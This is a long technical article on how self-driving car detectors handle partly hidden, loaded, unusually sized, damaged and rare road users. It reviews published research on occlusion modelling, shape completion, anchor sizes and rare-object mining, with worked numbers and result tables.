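*The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem*, a 2017 post on IEEE Spectrum's blog *Cars That Think*, described bicycles as a weak point of detectors. In it, Nuno Vasconcelos, a vision researcher at the University of California, San Diego, points out that bicycles vary more in appearance than cars, partly because "people hang stuff on them". A leading camera model of the time found 89% of the cars in a benchmark but only 74% of the bicycles. Those scores are now out of date, but a load still changes what the sensors record.

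Suppose a lidar sends out rays 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 50 m, they land about 0.17 m apart horizontally and 0.35 m apart vertically. A bicycle seen from the side is roughly 1.75 m long and 1.05 m high, so about 30 rays (ten columns of three) fall within its outline. Many of them pass between the spokes or through the open frame. If the solid parts fill 15% of the outline, only four or five rays return from the bicycle.

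If a solid bag 0.7 m square hangs over the bicycle's frame, about eight rays hit it, and nearly all of them return. The loaded bicycle may therefore have twice as many lidar points as the bare one, but most of them lie on a flat square. The load makes the object easier to detect but harder to recognise as a bicycle.

A simple score with invented numbers shows how much the covered parts can matter in the camera image. Suppose the detector adds up evidence in log-odds, where a total of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L). The score starts at −2, because most patches of a street do not contain a bicycle, and rises by 2 for each visible wheel and by 2 for the frame if it is visible. The load then covers the frame and one wheel.

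| Parts in view | Value of each covered part | Log-odds | Probability of a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wheels and frame | None covered | −2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.98 |
| One wheel | −1 | −2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
| One wheel | 0 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0.50 |

A covered part can count as −1 because the detector has learned to associate bicycles with thin tubes between two wheels, and a flat brown surface there usually means the object is something else. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.3 would drop the bicycle in the second row and keep it in the third.

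In the second row, the load lowers the score by six units. Two of those come from misreading the load, and handling occluders better could recover them. The other four come from parts that are out of sight, and the detector can only make up for them with other evidence. For example, if the rider's pedalling legs added 2 to the score, the probability in the third row would rise from 0.50 to 0.88.

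### Modelling the occluder separately

Kortylewski and colleagues designed a network that lets a covered part count for roughly nothing. Like other image networks, it computes features at each position on a coarse grid. It then compares them with a dictionary of patterns that often recur in the training images, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. For each class and viewpoint, an object model stores which patterns to expect at which positions. Separate occluder models, learned from pictures that contain none of the target objects, describe plain and textured surfaces in general. At position i, the features have a log-likelihood Eᵢ under the object model and Oᵢ under the best occluder model. The score for the class is

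s = Σ max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ).

Where a bag covers the bicycle's frame, the bicycle model fits the features badly, so Oᵢ goes into the sum. Oᵢ is the same for every class, so if the "car" and "motorbike" models also fit the bag badly, all three classes receive the same amount at that position and the bag doesn't affect which class scores highest. The positions where Oᵢ is larger also form a map of the occluder.

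The network uses each visible part to estimate the positions of the object's centre and two opposite corners of its box, then combines these estimates to draw the box. A visible front wheel can therefore help locate the hidden rear end.

Kortylewski and colleagues tested this design on photographs of vehicles behind real obstacles. They trained ResNeXt and a compositional version of it, first on unobstructed vehicles only and then with occluders pasted onto the training images. The table shows the percentage that each classified correctly:

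| Share hidden | Test images | ResNeXt | ResNeXt, pasted occluders | Compositional | Compositional, pasted occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,036 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 20–40% | 768 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| 40–60% | 306 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| 60–80% | 73 | 73.9 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

Without pasted occluders in training, the compositional network has a large lead on heavily hidden vehicles. With them, its lead in the bottom row shrinks to 2.8 points, or two images out of 73. The shorter paper that introduced these networks, also titled *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), concluded that a standard network classifies occluded objects poorly even after training on severe occlusion. That conclusion fits VGG-16, an older network that reached only 80.8% in the bottom row with pasted occluders, but it fits ResNeXt much less well. The main advantage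 of the compositional design seems to be that it copes with occlusion it has never seen in training.

Compositional networks also do worse with more classes. In a test with 100 classes of everyday objects and 60–80% of each object covered, a compositional network correctly classified 16.0% of the objects, and a ResNeXt trained on images with patches cut out classified 10.5%. These results are from 2020 and come from cropped photographs rather than a car's sensor data.

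### Evidence from the surroundings

If half of a bicycle is hidden, the rest of the scene may help to identify it. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, tested two ways to use this evidence. The first multiplies the detector's score for each class by how often that class appears in that type of scene. In their photographs of groceries, for example, cartons of orange juice make up 21% of the objects in the refrigerator but none in the cupboard. The second trains a separate detector for each type of scene.

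King and colleagues started from the detector YOLOv3, which had a recall of 70.3% on partly hidden groceries. Multiplying the scores raised recall only to 71.0%, but the separate detectors reached 85.5%. All the grocery photographs come from one home, so those detectors may have learned its shelves rather than anything general about cupboards. The researchers also tested on photographs of litter, but neither test involves driving.

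Relying on context can also make a detector miss the objects that matter most. If tomato soup has never appeared in the refrigerator, its score there is multiplied by zero, however clearly the tin is visible. A car that used the same rule could never recognise a cyclist on a motorway if its training data showed none there. Kortylewski and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which context causes a false detection. A detector has to accept weaker evidence to find strongly occluded aeroplanes, and a patch of blue sky may then be enough for it to report one that isn't there. They therefore reduced the weight of the context from 0.5 to 0.2.

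### Detecting that something is hidden

A car can make some use of a detection of a partly hidden pedestrian without inferring what the hidden part looks like. If it detects the occlusion, it can treat the pedestrian's estimated position as less certain. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a way to detect occlusion from a single camera by comparing two estimates of distance.

The first estimate uses the height of the pedestrian's box. For a camera with focal length f, a person of height S whose box is h pixels tall is about f × S / h away. Occlusion barely changes this estimate as long as the box still covers the whole person. The second estimate is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, taken from a network that estimates the distance to every visible surface. That surface is part of the pedestrian when he is in full view, but part of the car when a parked car covers his legs. In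 one KITTI image, the two estimates were 10.5 m and 10.7 m for a visible pedestrian, and 20.8 m and 13.6 m for an occluded one.

Only the ratio of the two estimates matters, and f and S are treated as constant, so the score reduces to

score = d_min × h,

where d_min is the distance to the nearest surface in the box. A low score indicates occlusion. The method needs no occlusion labels and no extra training. Given one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian from KITTI, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. With a partly occluded pedestrian instead, the figure is 78%. Distance alone does not explain the result, because the score works about as well among pedestrians at similar distances. On scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, it ranked 82% of pairs correctly, but the simulated camera stood 15 cm above the ground, as on a small robot.

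The method does not cover pedestrians the detector misses altogether. It also relies on people being similar in height. Heavy occlusion typically lowered the score by about 31%, but a child 1.1 m tall in full view would score about 40% lower than a typical adult at the same distance, so the method would probably flag her as heavily occluded. That error might make a car more cautious, but for the wrong reason. On the researchers' own recording from a robot on a real road, a version with a fixed threshold worked no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

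This test would probably miss a loaded bicycle. The bag hides the frame but hangs only a few centimetres in front of it, so the nearest surface in the box is almost as far away as the bicycle, and the two estimates agree. Bicycles and their loads also vary much more in height than adults do.

### Completing the outline in an image

Amodal completion means inferring the full extent of an object from its visible part. For a camera image, the result is usually a mask that includes the hidden pixels. *Learnable Shape Prototypes with Occlusion-Geometry-Guided Injection for Amodal Instance Segmentation* (Zhang, Wang and Ye, 2026) presents a model called GRASP that does this. Its inputs are the image and a mask of the object's visible pixels, which another model has to supply.

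GRASP computes features for each small patch of the image and compares them with 128 prototypes, which are lists of numbers that come to represent typical shapes during training. It blends the prototypes into a correction for each patch. A gate then sets how much of that correction to apply, according to

gate = σ(αd + β),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, α and β are learned, and d is the distance from the edge of the visible mask, negative inside it and positive outside. The typical shapes therefore have most influence far from the visible part, where the image offers least evidence. From the corrected features, GRASP predicts both the hidden region and the complete mask.

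Zhang and colleagues tested GRASP on KINS, a set of KITTI traffic images with complete masks, mostly of vehicles. They report the IoU for the hidden region alone, a stricter test than the IoU for the whole object, because a model can score well on the whole object just by copying the visible part. With correct visible masks as input, GRASP scored 62.6% on the hidden region. Its score peaked at 70.6% for objects 25–50% hidden and fell to 50.7% for those more than 75% hidden.

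The score was 55.2% when the visible masks came from another model, as they would have to in a car. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 53.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 69% of GRASP's loss to the test cropping each image to a box around the visible part, which can remove the region the model has to fill in. A detector that shrinks its boxes could cause the same problem for a completion model that works from them.

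### Completing the shape in a point cloud

A mask shows where the hidden part would appear in the picture, but the planner needs a box in 3D. Xu and colleagues built a lidar detector, BtcDet, that estimates the missing shape before it draws the box. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers build an approximately complete shape for each labelled object. They mirror the points of cars and cyclists across the middle of the box, then fill the remaining gaps with points from the three best-matching objects in other frames.
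2. BtcDet divides the space around the lidar into cells by distance and by horizontal and vertical angle. All the cells behind a reflecting surface then lie in line with it, so the model can mark every cell that the surface may hide. It also marks cells at the edges of areas from which no pulse returned.
3. A network estimates the probability that each marked cell contains part of an object. During training, the shapes from the first step supply the correct answers. Cells in the missing regions, where the answers depend on borrowed points, have only a fifth of the normal weight.
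4. BtcDet transfers the probabilities to an ordinary 3D grid and joins them to the features that it has computed from the real lidar points.
5. The detector proposes boxes from the combined features, then adjusts each box using the features and probabilities in and just around it.

If a van hides the front half of a car, BtcDet can assign a high probability to the cells where the front should be, and the detector can then use those probabilities to extend the box into them.

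On KITTI's validation set, BtcDet had an AP of 70.1 for cyclists in the hardest group, compared with 66.8 for PV-RCNN. For vehicles at the harder level of the Waymo data, it scored 70.1, compared with 66.6 for the best of the other detectors. A further test showed that most of the gain came from the estimated shapes. Without any completion, the model had an AP of 83.7 for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI. Adding only a map of the cells that might hide something raised this to 84.0, while adding the estimated shapes raised it to 86.6. That is still far below the 99% that PV-RCNN reached when the researchers filled the gaps themselves. BtcDet dates from 2022, and newer detectors such as STELLAR also use earlier frames.

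Newer models can generate a complete surface, but mainly for robots that handle objects. *Reconstruction by Generation* (Zadaianchuk, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes RecGen, which estimates an object's full 3D shape and position together from one or two images with depth. The researchers trained it on 198,000 computer models of objects and parts, many of them partly hidden by other objects in a scene. They tested it on real pictures of small objects and on rendered pictures of object parts like those a robot might have to move.

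On the real pictures, RecGen's combined error in shape and position rose from 0.044 for objects at most 3% hidden to 0.073 for those 40–70% hidden. The error of SAM3D, its closest competitor, rose from 0.053 to 0.116. However, RecGen estimated overall size, the property of a completed shape that matters most for driving, to within 5% for only 38–61% of the objects, depending on the dataset. RecGen also requires a mask of the object as input, so it does not solve the problem of detecting the object.

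### When the hidden shape is unusual

All of these completion models rely on a shape prior, meaning what they have learned about how objects usually look. This works when the hidden part is ordinary. But a model trained mainly on bicycles without loads may complete the hidden half of a loaded bicycle as if it had no load.

Xu and colleagues built BtcDet's training data on the assumptions that most road users resemble a limited number of prototypes and that vehicles and cyclists are roughly symmetric. If a cyclist has a large bag on the left and it is in view, mirroring adds a nonexistent second bag on the right. If the bag is hidden, the points borrowed from other cyclists will probably come from ones without a bag, and the bag's space will be marked as empty in the training data.

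The most direct evidence of such errors comes from GRASP's failures on COCOA, a collection of everyday photographs. In one photograph, a dog in a hat partly covers a person's arm, and GRASP outlined the dog and the hat instead of the arm. In another, a seated person is partly behind some handheld objects, and GRASP extended the body into the sofa. According to Zhang and colleagues, both failures occur because the gate opens wherever a patch is far from the visible part, but nothing checks whether the blended prototypes suit the object. When the visible evidence is weak, the result moves towards the nearest typical shape.

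They also forced the gate almost fully open everywhere on KINS, so that typical shapes influenced the visible regions as strongly as the hidden ones. The score for hidden regions fell from 62.6% to 50.8%. Part of that fall may be because they changed the gate without retraining the rest of the model. On KINS, GRASP's most common error was a slightly misplaced outline around a small, distant object. This is weak evidence against the objection, because most objects in KINS are ordinary vehicles.

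RecGen provides a more controlled test. Zadaianchuk and colleagues trained one version of the model with object parts and one without. Both did about equally well on whole objects, with average shape errors of 0.042 and 0.040. On parts, the error was 0.033 for the version trained on them and 0.073 for the other. The model's general ability to complete shapes did not carry over well to a kind of shape missing from its training data. However, the parts also come from a different kind of scene, in which most occlusion is an object blocking the view of its own surfaces, so unfamiliar shape may not explain the whole difference.

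*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) changes the training images more drastically. The experiment took two copies of a network that had learned to fill in masked parts of pictures and trained them further. One copy trained on 100,000 natural images, and the other on versions that kept some of the texture, colour and coarse form but disrupted the structure of the objects. Given the same visible patches, the second copy was worse at continuing the hidden structure. The experiment did not involve traffic, but the result supports the view that completion depends on the shapes a model has learned from.

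In *A Modular Framework for Single-View 3D Reconstruction of Indoor Environments* (2025), a general completion model called Pix2gestalt did worst on indoor objects in a comparison made only by eye. The paper attributes this to a lack of specialised training. *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* (2025) reports that existing methods often cut objects short rather than complete them, and that some standard metrics give these incomplete results higher scores. A model can therefore fail on an unusual object by adding a typical part that isn't there or by adding nothing. The first error may make a car brake needlessly, and the second may make it pass too close to the object.

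A wrong guess does less harm when other evidence can override it. BtcDet keeps the real lidar points and adds its guesses as probabilities, so points on a visible bag can still extend the box. When Xu and colleagues converted the probabilities to yes-or-no answers, AP for cars fell from 86.6 to 85.6. But if the bag is hidden, there may be no evidence to correct the guess.

The load hides part of the bicycle, but it is also part of what the car must avoid. A model that treats the bag only as an occluder could infer the hidden part of the bicycle correctly and still return a box too narrow to include the bag. None of these experiments hides part of an unusual road user and measures the error in its completed box. A simulator could provide this test. Onyenweaku and colleagues already rendered each CARLA scene twice, with and without the occluding objects. Doing the same with cargo bicycles and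 unusual trailers would show which parts were visible to the detector and what it should have inferred.

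## Unusual shapes within a familiar class

A detector can put the wrong bounding box around an unusually shaped vehicle even when nothing stands in front of it. Some sides of every vehicle face away from the sensors, so the detector estimates where they are based on the vehicles in its training data. This works well for a family car of ordinary length, but the estimate can be far off for a truck pulling a trailer or a car with a crushed bonnet.

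### How a detector learns a typical size

In a 2020 interview with CVPR Daily, a conference newsletter, a researcher compared this estimate to how people use memory. A person who sees only the front of an oncoming car can imagine its length because they remember similar cars, but they misjudge it in a country where cars are larger or smaller.

Many lidar detectors have typical object sizes built in, in the form of anchors, which are boxes of fixed size that the detector uses as first guesses. *AdaptiveShape* (Sick, Walter and Abhau, 2023) describes how training with anchors usually works. Each cell of the overhead grid has anchors with the average dimensions of a class, in two headings at right angles to each other. If an anchor's overlap (IoU) with a labelled box is above an upper threshold, the anchor becomes a positive example, and the detector learns to report an object there. An anchor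 whose IoU is below a lower threshold becomes an example of background, and one between the two thresholds has no effect on training.

The detector also learns how to correct the anchor. For length, the usual formula is

l = lₐ × eᵗ,

where lₐ is the anchor's length and t is a number that the network computes from the lidar points. If t is 0, the box has exactly the anchor's length.

Suppose the lidar sees only the rear of a car, and half of the training cars with that rear are 4 m long and half are 5 m long. The network cannot determine the length from these points. If training penalises the squared error in length, the best prediction is the average, about 4.5 m, which is wrong by about 0.5 m for every one of these cars. A 6 m car with the same rear would also get a box of about 4.5 m, which is about 1.5 m too short.

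Vehicles of unusual size also provide fewer positive examples to learn from. If an anchor needs an IoU of 0.6 to count as a positive example and truck anchors are 8 m long, a 16 m truck with a semi-trailer has no anchor that qualifies. Even an equally wide anchor that lies entirely inside the truck has an IoU of only 8/16, or 0.5. The software then falls back on a single anchor at the truck's centre, whereas an ordinary car matches several anchors around its centre. Vehicles of normal size have the same problem when they are at about 45° to the grid.

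Sick and colleagues at the vehicle-parts supplier ZF replaced the IoU rule with an ellipse that follows each object's length, width and heading. Anchors inside the ellipse count as positive examples, so a long truck provides more of them than a car does. They tested this on their own recordings from southern Germany, many of them from company yards with trailers and forklifts. AP for trucks rose from 29.7 to 40.6, while AP for cars hardly changed (89.5 to 89.9). Their scoring accepted a truck that the detector had labelled as a car, so confusion between the two classes does not explain the low truck scores.

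Their best version scored 51.5 for trucks within 50 m, compared with 93.5 for cars. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because trailers that look alike from the front or back can differ greatly in length, and the far end is often hidden. Sick and colleagues suggest checking whether the detector has placed the front or rear face correctly, because that matters more for avoiding a collision than the overlap of the whole box.

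Detectors without fixed anchors also have this problem. CenterPoint marks each object's centre on a map and estimates its size from that point, but it still learns sizes from the training data.

Training can also teach a detector the wrong shape for a class. A common training technique copies labelled objects, with their lidar points, into other scenes. If it copies a truck without its semi-trailer, the truck's points stop abruptly where the trailer's bounding box begins, and the detector learns a shape that no real truck has. When Sick and colleagues copied truck and trailer together, AP for trucks rose from 43.7 to 45.9.

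### German and American cars

Because cars differ in size between countries, researchers can test how strongly a detector relies on the sizes it has learned. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States is a Ford pickup about 5 m long, while the best-selling one in Germany is a Volkswagen Golf about 4 m long. They trained PointRCNN, a lidar detector, on each of five datasets and tested it on all of them. The datasets were KITTI, which is German, nuScenes, and three from the United States (Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo).

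The table shows AP for unoccluded cars within 30 m, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. "Overhead" compares the boxes' outlines on the ground, and "3D" also includes their height.

| Trained on | KITTI, overhead | KITTI, 3D | Waymo, overhead | Waymo, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.0 | 82.5 | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 69.5 | 33.9 | 83.8 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 49.7 | 13.4 | 78.8 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 74.3 | 39.4 | 87.0 | 64.7 |
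| Waymo | 51.9 | 13.1 | 90.1 | 85.3 |

The detector trained on German cars scores 82.5 in Germany and 11.9 on the Waymo data. The detector trained on Waymo loses about as much when tested on the German data. In the bird's-eye-view evaluation, the detector trained on Lyft data does almost as well on the Waymo data as the one trained on Waymo. This fits the idea that car size causes the loss, since the Lyft and Waymo datasets both come from the United States.

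An AP of 11.9 can result from inaccurate boxes as well as from missed cars. If a detector draws a box 4.8 m long, 2.1 m wide and 1.8 m high around a car that measures 4.0 by 1.8 by 1.5 m, the IoU seen from above is 7.2/10.1, or 0.71, which just passes the threshold. In 3D it is 10.8/18.1, or 0.60, which fails. Because moderate errors in length, width and height multiply, a detector that finds every car but makes each box a little too large could have a 3D AP close to zero. *train in germany*, a set of reading notes on the paper on GitHub, also points out that the gap between countries is much smaller with a lower IoU threshold.

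To correct for size, Wang and colleagues estimate the difference in average car size between the two places, for example from sales figures. They then resize each labelled car in the training data by that difference, along with the lidar points inside its box, and train the detector further on the resized data. In their main result, this raised 3D AP for the easiest cars by 41.4 points. According to the GitHub notes, the remaining gaps were mostly a few percentage points, and resizing only the detector's output boxes worked less well because it tended to overcorrect.

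Wang and colleagues conclude that car size is the main obstacle to using a detector in another country. A later study supports this for Germany and the United States, but less so elsewhere. Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, left the trained detector as it was and changed only the size of its anchors at test time. In the formula above, this changes lₐ but not the network that computes t. The table shows 3D AP for cars with SECOND, an anchor-based detector:

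| Trained on | Tested on | Original anchor | Best anchor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | KITTI | 16.4 | 66.8 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 5.0 | 41.6 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 18.7 | 21.3 |

The result in the first row required no retraining, so SECOND must already have recognised most of the German cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size. Eskandar and colleagues conclude that such detectors learn a general idea of a car, but at the wrong scale for the new place.

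In the last row, a new anchor hardly helps. Size can't be the main cause of the loss there, because cars in the Waymo and nuScenes data are about the same size. But the nuScenes lidar has 32 lines instead of 64 and covers a different range of vertical angles, so the points on a car form a different pattern.

The gain in the first row is also a kind of upper limit, because the researchers chose the anchor by trying different sizes on labelled data from the new place. They say they do not propose this as a way to prepare for an unknown place. The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even where the cars in the new place were larger on average. If average size were the only problem, a larger anchor should have worked best there, so the new anchor probably also corrects some other error. The gain varied between detectors. PV-RCNN, which also computes features from individual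 points, rose only from 9.7 to 40.9 on KITTI, and PointPillars stayed near zero when moved from nuScenes to KITTI.

Another option is to train on a wider range of sizes. When Eskandar and colleagues randomly resized the cars in the Waymo training data, SECOND's AP rose from 16.4 to 41.9 on KITTI but fell from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo and from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes. CenterPoint showed the same pattern. It does not use anchors, yet it scored only 13.9 on KITTI without the resizing.

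All of these scores predate 2025 and come from public research models, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current robotaxi would lose abroad. But the size mismatch they illustrate can also be a problem at home. Correcting the average size helps when all the cars in a new place are smaller, but not when one unusually long vehicle appears among ordinary ones, because an anchor that suits the long vehicle would fit the others worse.

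### Damaged cars and old cars

Cars can be unusual in shape as well as size. A crash changes a car's surface, and an old sports car has different proportions throughout. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test set of such cars and a training method that deforms ordinary ones.

A simulated dent has to look right to a lidar. Each laser pulse leaves the sensor in a fixed direction, so a dent in a door does not move points sideways. The pulse hits the metal a little later, and its point lies farther away along the same line. Earlier methods moved, added or deleted points more freely and produced shapes that no lidar would record. 3D-VField works as follows:

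1. Software fills a box the size of a typical car with 1,656 arrows, 20 cm apart. Each arrow says how far and in which direction to push the points near it.
2. An optimiser adjusts the arrows so that a detector becomes less confident about the cars they deform. One set of arrows has to work on every training car seen from a similar angle, so it cannot exploit the details of a single car. The researchers make six sets for each of 12 angles.
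3. To deform a car, the software scales the arrows to its size. If v is the arrow nearest to a lidar point p, and u is a vector of length 1 from the sensor towards that point, the basic move is

   p′ = p + (v · u)u.

While the detector trains, the software picks one car in each scene and deforms it with a randomly chosen set of arrows. An arrow moves a point only along the laser's path, so an arrow 20 cm long at 60° to the path moves the point by 10 cm. To keep the surface smooth, the software combines the moves from the two nearest arrows. It also limits the arrows to 30 cm in any direction.

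When Lehner and colleagues deformed every car in each training scene instead of only one, AP on KITTI fell from 77.1 to 59.3, because the detector had no normal cars to train on.

The CrashD test set comes from a driving simulator with realistic crash physics. It has 12 normal car models, which resemble most cars on German and American roads, and seven rare ones, including old cars from several regions, a very small car and a wedge-shaped sports car. The simulator crashed other vehicles into them from the front, rear or side, at three levels of force. It then placed one to five of the damaged cars in an empty car park, 10 to 40 m from a simulated lidar modelled on KITTI's, with the damage facing the sensor. It then repaired the cars and recorded them again in the same positions. CrashD contains 46,936 cars, half damaged and half intact.

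The repaired cars make this an unusually clean experiment. Distance, angle and model are the same in both recordings, so the damage accounts for the difference in score. The researchers also prevented cars from hiding one another, which separates the effect of shape from that of occlusion. They trained three detectors on KITTI, with and without 3D-VField, and tested them on CrashD with no further training. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

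| Detector | Normal, intact | Normal, damaged | Rare, intact | Rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.2 | 43.7 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| PointPillars with 3D-VField | 68.0 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| SECOND | 72.7 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 32.8 |
| SECOND with 3D-VField | 76.5 | 60.5 | 47.5 | 36.1 |
| Part-A² | 83.1 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 52.3 |
| Part-A² with 3D-VField | 88.8 | 73.8 | 81.1 | 61.3 |

Damage lowered every detector's score by between 9 and 22 points. Rare designs lowered the scores of PointPillars and SECOND more than damage did. Lehner and colleagues suggest this is because a crash usually leaves part of the car intact, while a rare design differs everywhere. Part-A² did much better on rare designs. It learns where each point lies within a car, so it may rely more on parts such as wheels, which old and new cars share.

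3D-VField improved all 12 scores and left AP on KITTI almost unchanged. It also raised PointPillars' AP on real American cars in the Waymo data from 40.9 to 44.6. Random deformations under the same limits raised the Waymo score by less than a point and slightly lowered the scores on CrashD, so learning the arrows seems to matter.

For normal cars hit from the front or rear, 3D-VField improved Part-A²'s AP more after hard crashes (14 points) than after light ones (10 points). It helped Part-A² least with rare cars that another vehicle had hit hard from the side. Without 3D-VField, AP fell from 75.1 on the intact cars to 32.2 on the damaged ones, and 3D-VField raised AP on the damaged cars only to 36.7. Such a crash may push the bodywork in by much more than 3D-VField's 30 cm deformation limit. Lehner and colleagues tried limits of 40 and 60 cm, but these made the deformed cars less plausible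 and lowered AP on KITTI.

As in the comparison between countries, a low AP mostly reflects poor boxes. Lehner and colleagues also counted how many cars PointPillars found at different IoU thresholds, and their counts give these miss rates:

| Cars | Missed at IoU 0.5 | With 3D-VField | Missed at IoU 0.7 | With 3D-VField |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, intact | 1.0% | 0.2% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| Normal, damaged | 2.3% | 0.8% | 41.9% | 34.6% |
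| Rare, intact | 0.5% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 36.3% |
| Rare, damaged | 2.1% | 1.1% | 60.3% | 49.1% |

PointPillars found about 98% of the rare damaged cars at the lower threshold and about 40% at the higher one. Damage roughly doubled or quadrupled the share of cars missed at the 0.5 threshold, whereas rare intact cars were no harder to find than normal ones, only harder to enclose in an accurate bounding box.

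Size seems to be part of the difficulty with rare cars. Lehner and colleagues tested the size correction from Wang and colleagues, using the average dimensions of the cars in CrashD. On its own, it raised PointPillars' AP for rare intact cars from 34.1 to 60.5, a larger gain than 3D-VField's. Together, the two methods reached 86.3 for rare intact cars and 76.4 for rare damaged ones. However, the correction requires the average size of the unusual cars in advance, which is not available to a detector on the road.

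Cars are also easy to find in CrashD because its scenes contain only cars and the ground. The dataset therefore doesn't test whether a detector would mistake a wreck for a pile of debris. On a real street, detectors would probably miss a larger share of damaged cars at the 0.5 threshold. The test objects don't include vans, trucks or buses because KITTI's "car" label excludes them.

### Searching recordings for rare vehicles

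Deformed cars substitute for real examples of rare cars. A company with a large fleet already has many real examples in its recordings, but annotators cannot label everything, and a random sample would be mostly ordinary cars. Jiang and colleagues used their measure of rarity to choose which objects to label.

Their normalizing flow estimates how common an object's features are. It learns a reversible transformation that turns the features x, reduced to ten numbers, into values z that follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of the original features then follows from

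log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

The first term is easy to compute because the formula for the bell shape is known. The second accounts for stretching. If the transformation spreads a small region of x over a region of z twice as large, the examples in that region are packed twice as densely in x as in z.

The researchers kept the human labels for 10% of the Waymo training recordings and treated the rest as unlabelled. They trained a detector and the flow on the labelled 10%, then ran both on the rest. Annotators labelled the whole track of each object to which the flow assigned the lowest density, stopping at 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those available. A stronger model labelled the remaining objects, and the researchers retrained the detector on all the data.

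To see whether the search found unusual vehicles, Jiang and colleagues counted how many of the chosen tracks belonged to vehicles longer than 7 m:

| How the tracks were chosen | Share longer than 7 m |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Five detectors disagree about the object | 13.7% |
| Same, without distant objects or those with few points | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without distant objects or those with few points | 31.9% |

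The researchers use the third row as evidence for separating rare objects from hard ones. Detectors disagree about both, so removing the hard objects should leave a larger share of rare ones. The test is not quite fair, because a large truck returns more lidar points than a car at the same distance, so keeping only objects with more than 200 points favours large vehicles whether or not they are rare. Another result supports the distinction better. When the researchers used the true labels to select objects that the detector had located poorly or with little confidence, this favoured hard objects, and training on them did not help.

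The paper's abstract reports a 30.97% improvement for rare objects. This is the relative increase in AP for vehicles longer than 7 m, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, over the detector trained mostly on machine-made labels. AP for these vehicles rose by 13.5 points, from 0.436 to about 0.571, still below the 0.602 of the detector trained entirely on human labels. The search therefore recovered most of the AP lost by using machine-made labels. When annotators labelled about 6% of the remaining tracks instead of 3%, the detector matched the one trained entirely on human labels.

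At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.7, the three versions that used the search scored between 0.415 and 0.443 for long vehicles, below the fully labelled detector's 0.458. Length is also a crude measure of rareness, because it counts an ordinary city bus as rare but not a small car with a strange body. For the 5% of vehicles that the flow rated rarest, the version with 6% of the tracks had an AP of 0.126, compared with 0.178 for full labels.

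Both of those scores are very low, and so was the score for pedestrians with rare shapes, such as people in Halloween costumes, an example Jiang and colleagues give. With full human labels, AP was 0.757 for all pedestrians and 0.111 for the rarest 5%. Annotators had mislabelled some of the rarest objects, for example by marking traffic cones as vehicles, and a detector that correctly ignored those would lose points. The true figures for rare shapes are therefore probably somewhat higher, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. These results date from 2022 and come from a detector that processed only one frame at a time.

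### Loads

A load can give an ordinary car an unusual shape. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) found that a rooftop object shaped specifically to confuse a lidar detector could hide the car beneath it in 80% of cases. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) showed that detectors using both cameras and lidar were also vulnerable.

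The 80% figure comes from a deliberate attack on a particular detector. An object designed to attack a detector called PIXOR succeeded on 77% of cars with PIXOR, but on only 20% with PointRCNN and 8% with PointPillars. A car counts as detected only if its predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box, so some of the "hidden" cars may have had an inaccurate box rather than no box.

The result for ordinary loads is more relevant to everyday driving. Tu and colleagues report that a random object on the roof reduced accuracy only slightly. According to Lehner and colleagues, the tests also included canoes and couches. The researchers simulated these loads by adding lidar points from computer models to KITTI recordings. Training on cars with random shapes on their roofs made the detector much less likely to miss a car with a strange load.

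Ordinary roof loads did little harm to detection, perhaps because they leave the car's sides and wheels in view. That result does not carry over to a bicycle whose frame is behind its load. It also does not cover a load that sticks out, because Tu and colleagues placed all their objects on top of cars.

The usual scoring could also hide the error when a load sticks out. Suppose planks extend 1.5 m behind a car 4.5 m long, and the detector boxes only the car. If the labelled box includes the planks, the IoU is 4.5/6, or 0.75, and the detection counts as correct. If the label leaves the planks out, the detector's box matches it perfectly. In both cases the score would not show that the detector had missed the part a following car would hit first. Labels do vary on this point. The rarest objects that Jiang and colleagues found included separate boxes around protruding ducts and a truck's loading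 ramp.

The same applies to a cargo bicycle. If it is 2.5 m long and the detector predicts a length of 1.8 m, as for an ordinary bicycle, the IoU is 0.72 at best. KITTI requires an IoU of only 0.5 for cyclists, so this would count as a correct detection even if the missing 0.7 m is the front compartment where the children sit.

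## Rare categories and objects with no category

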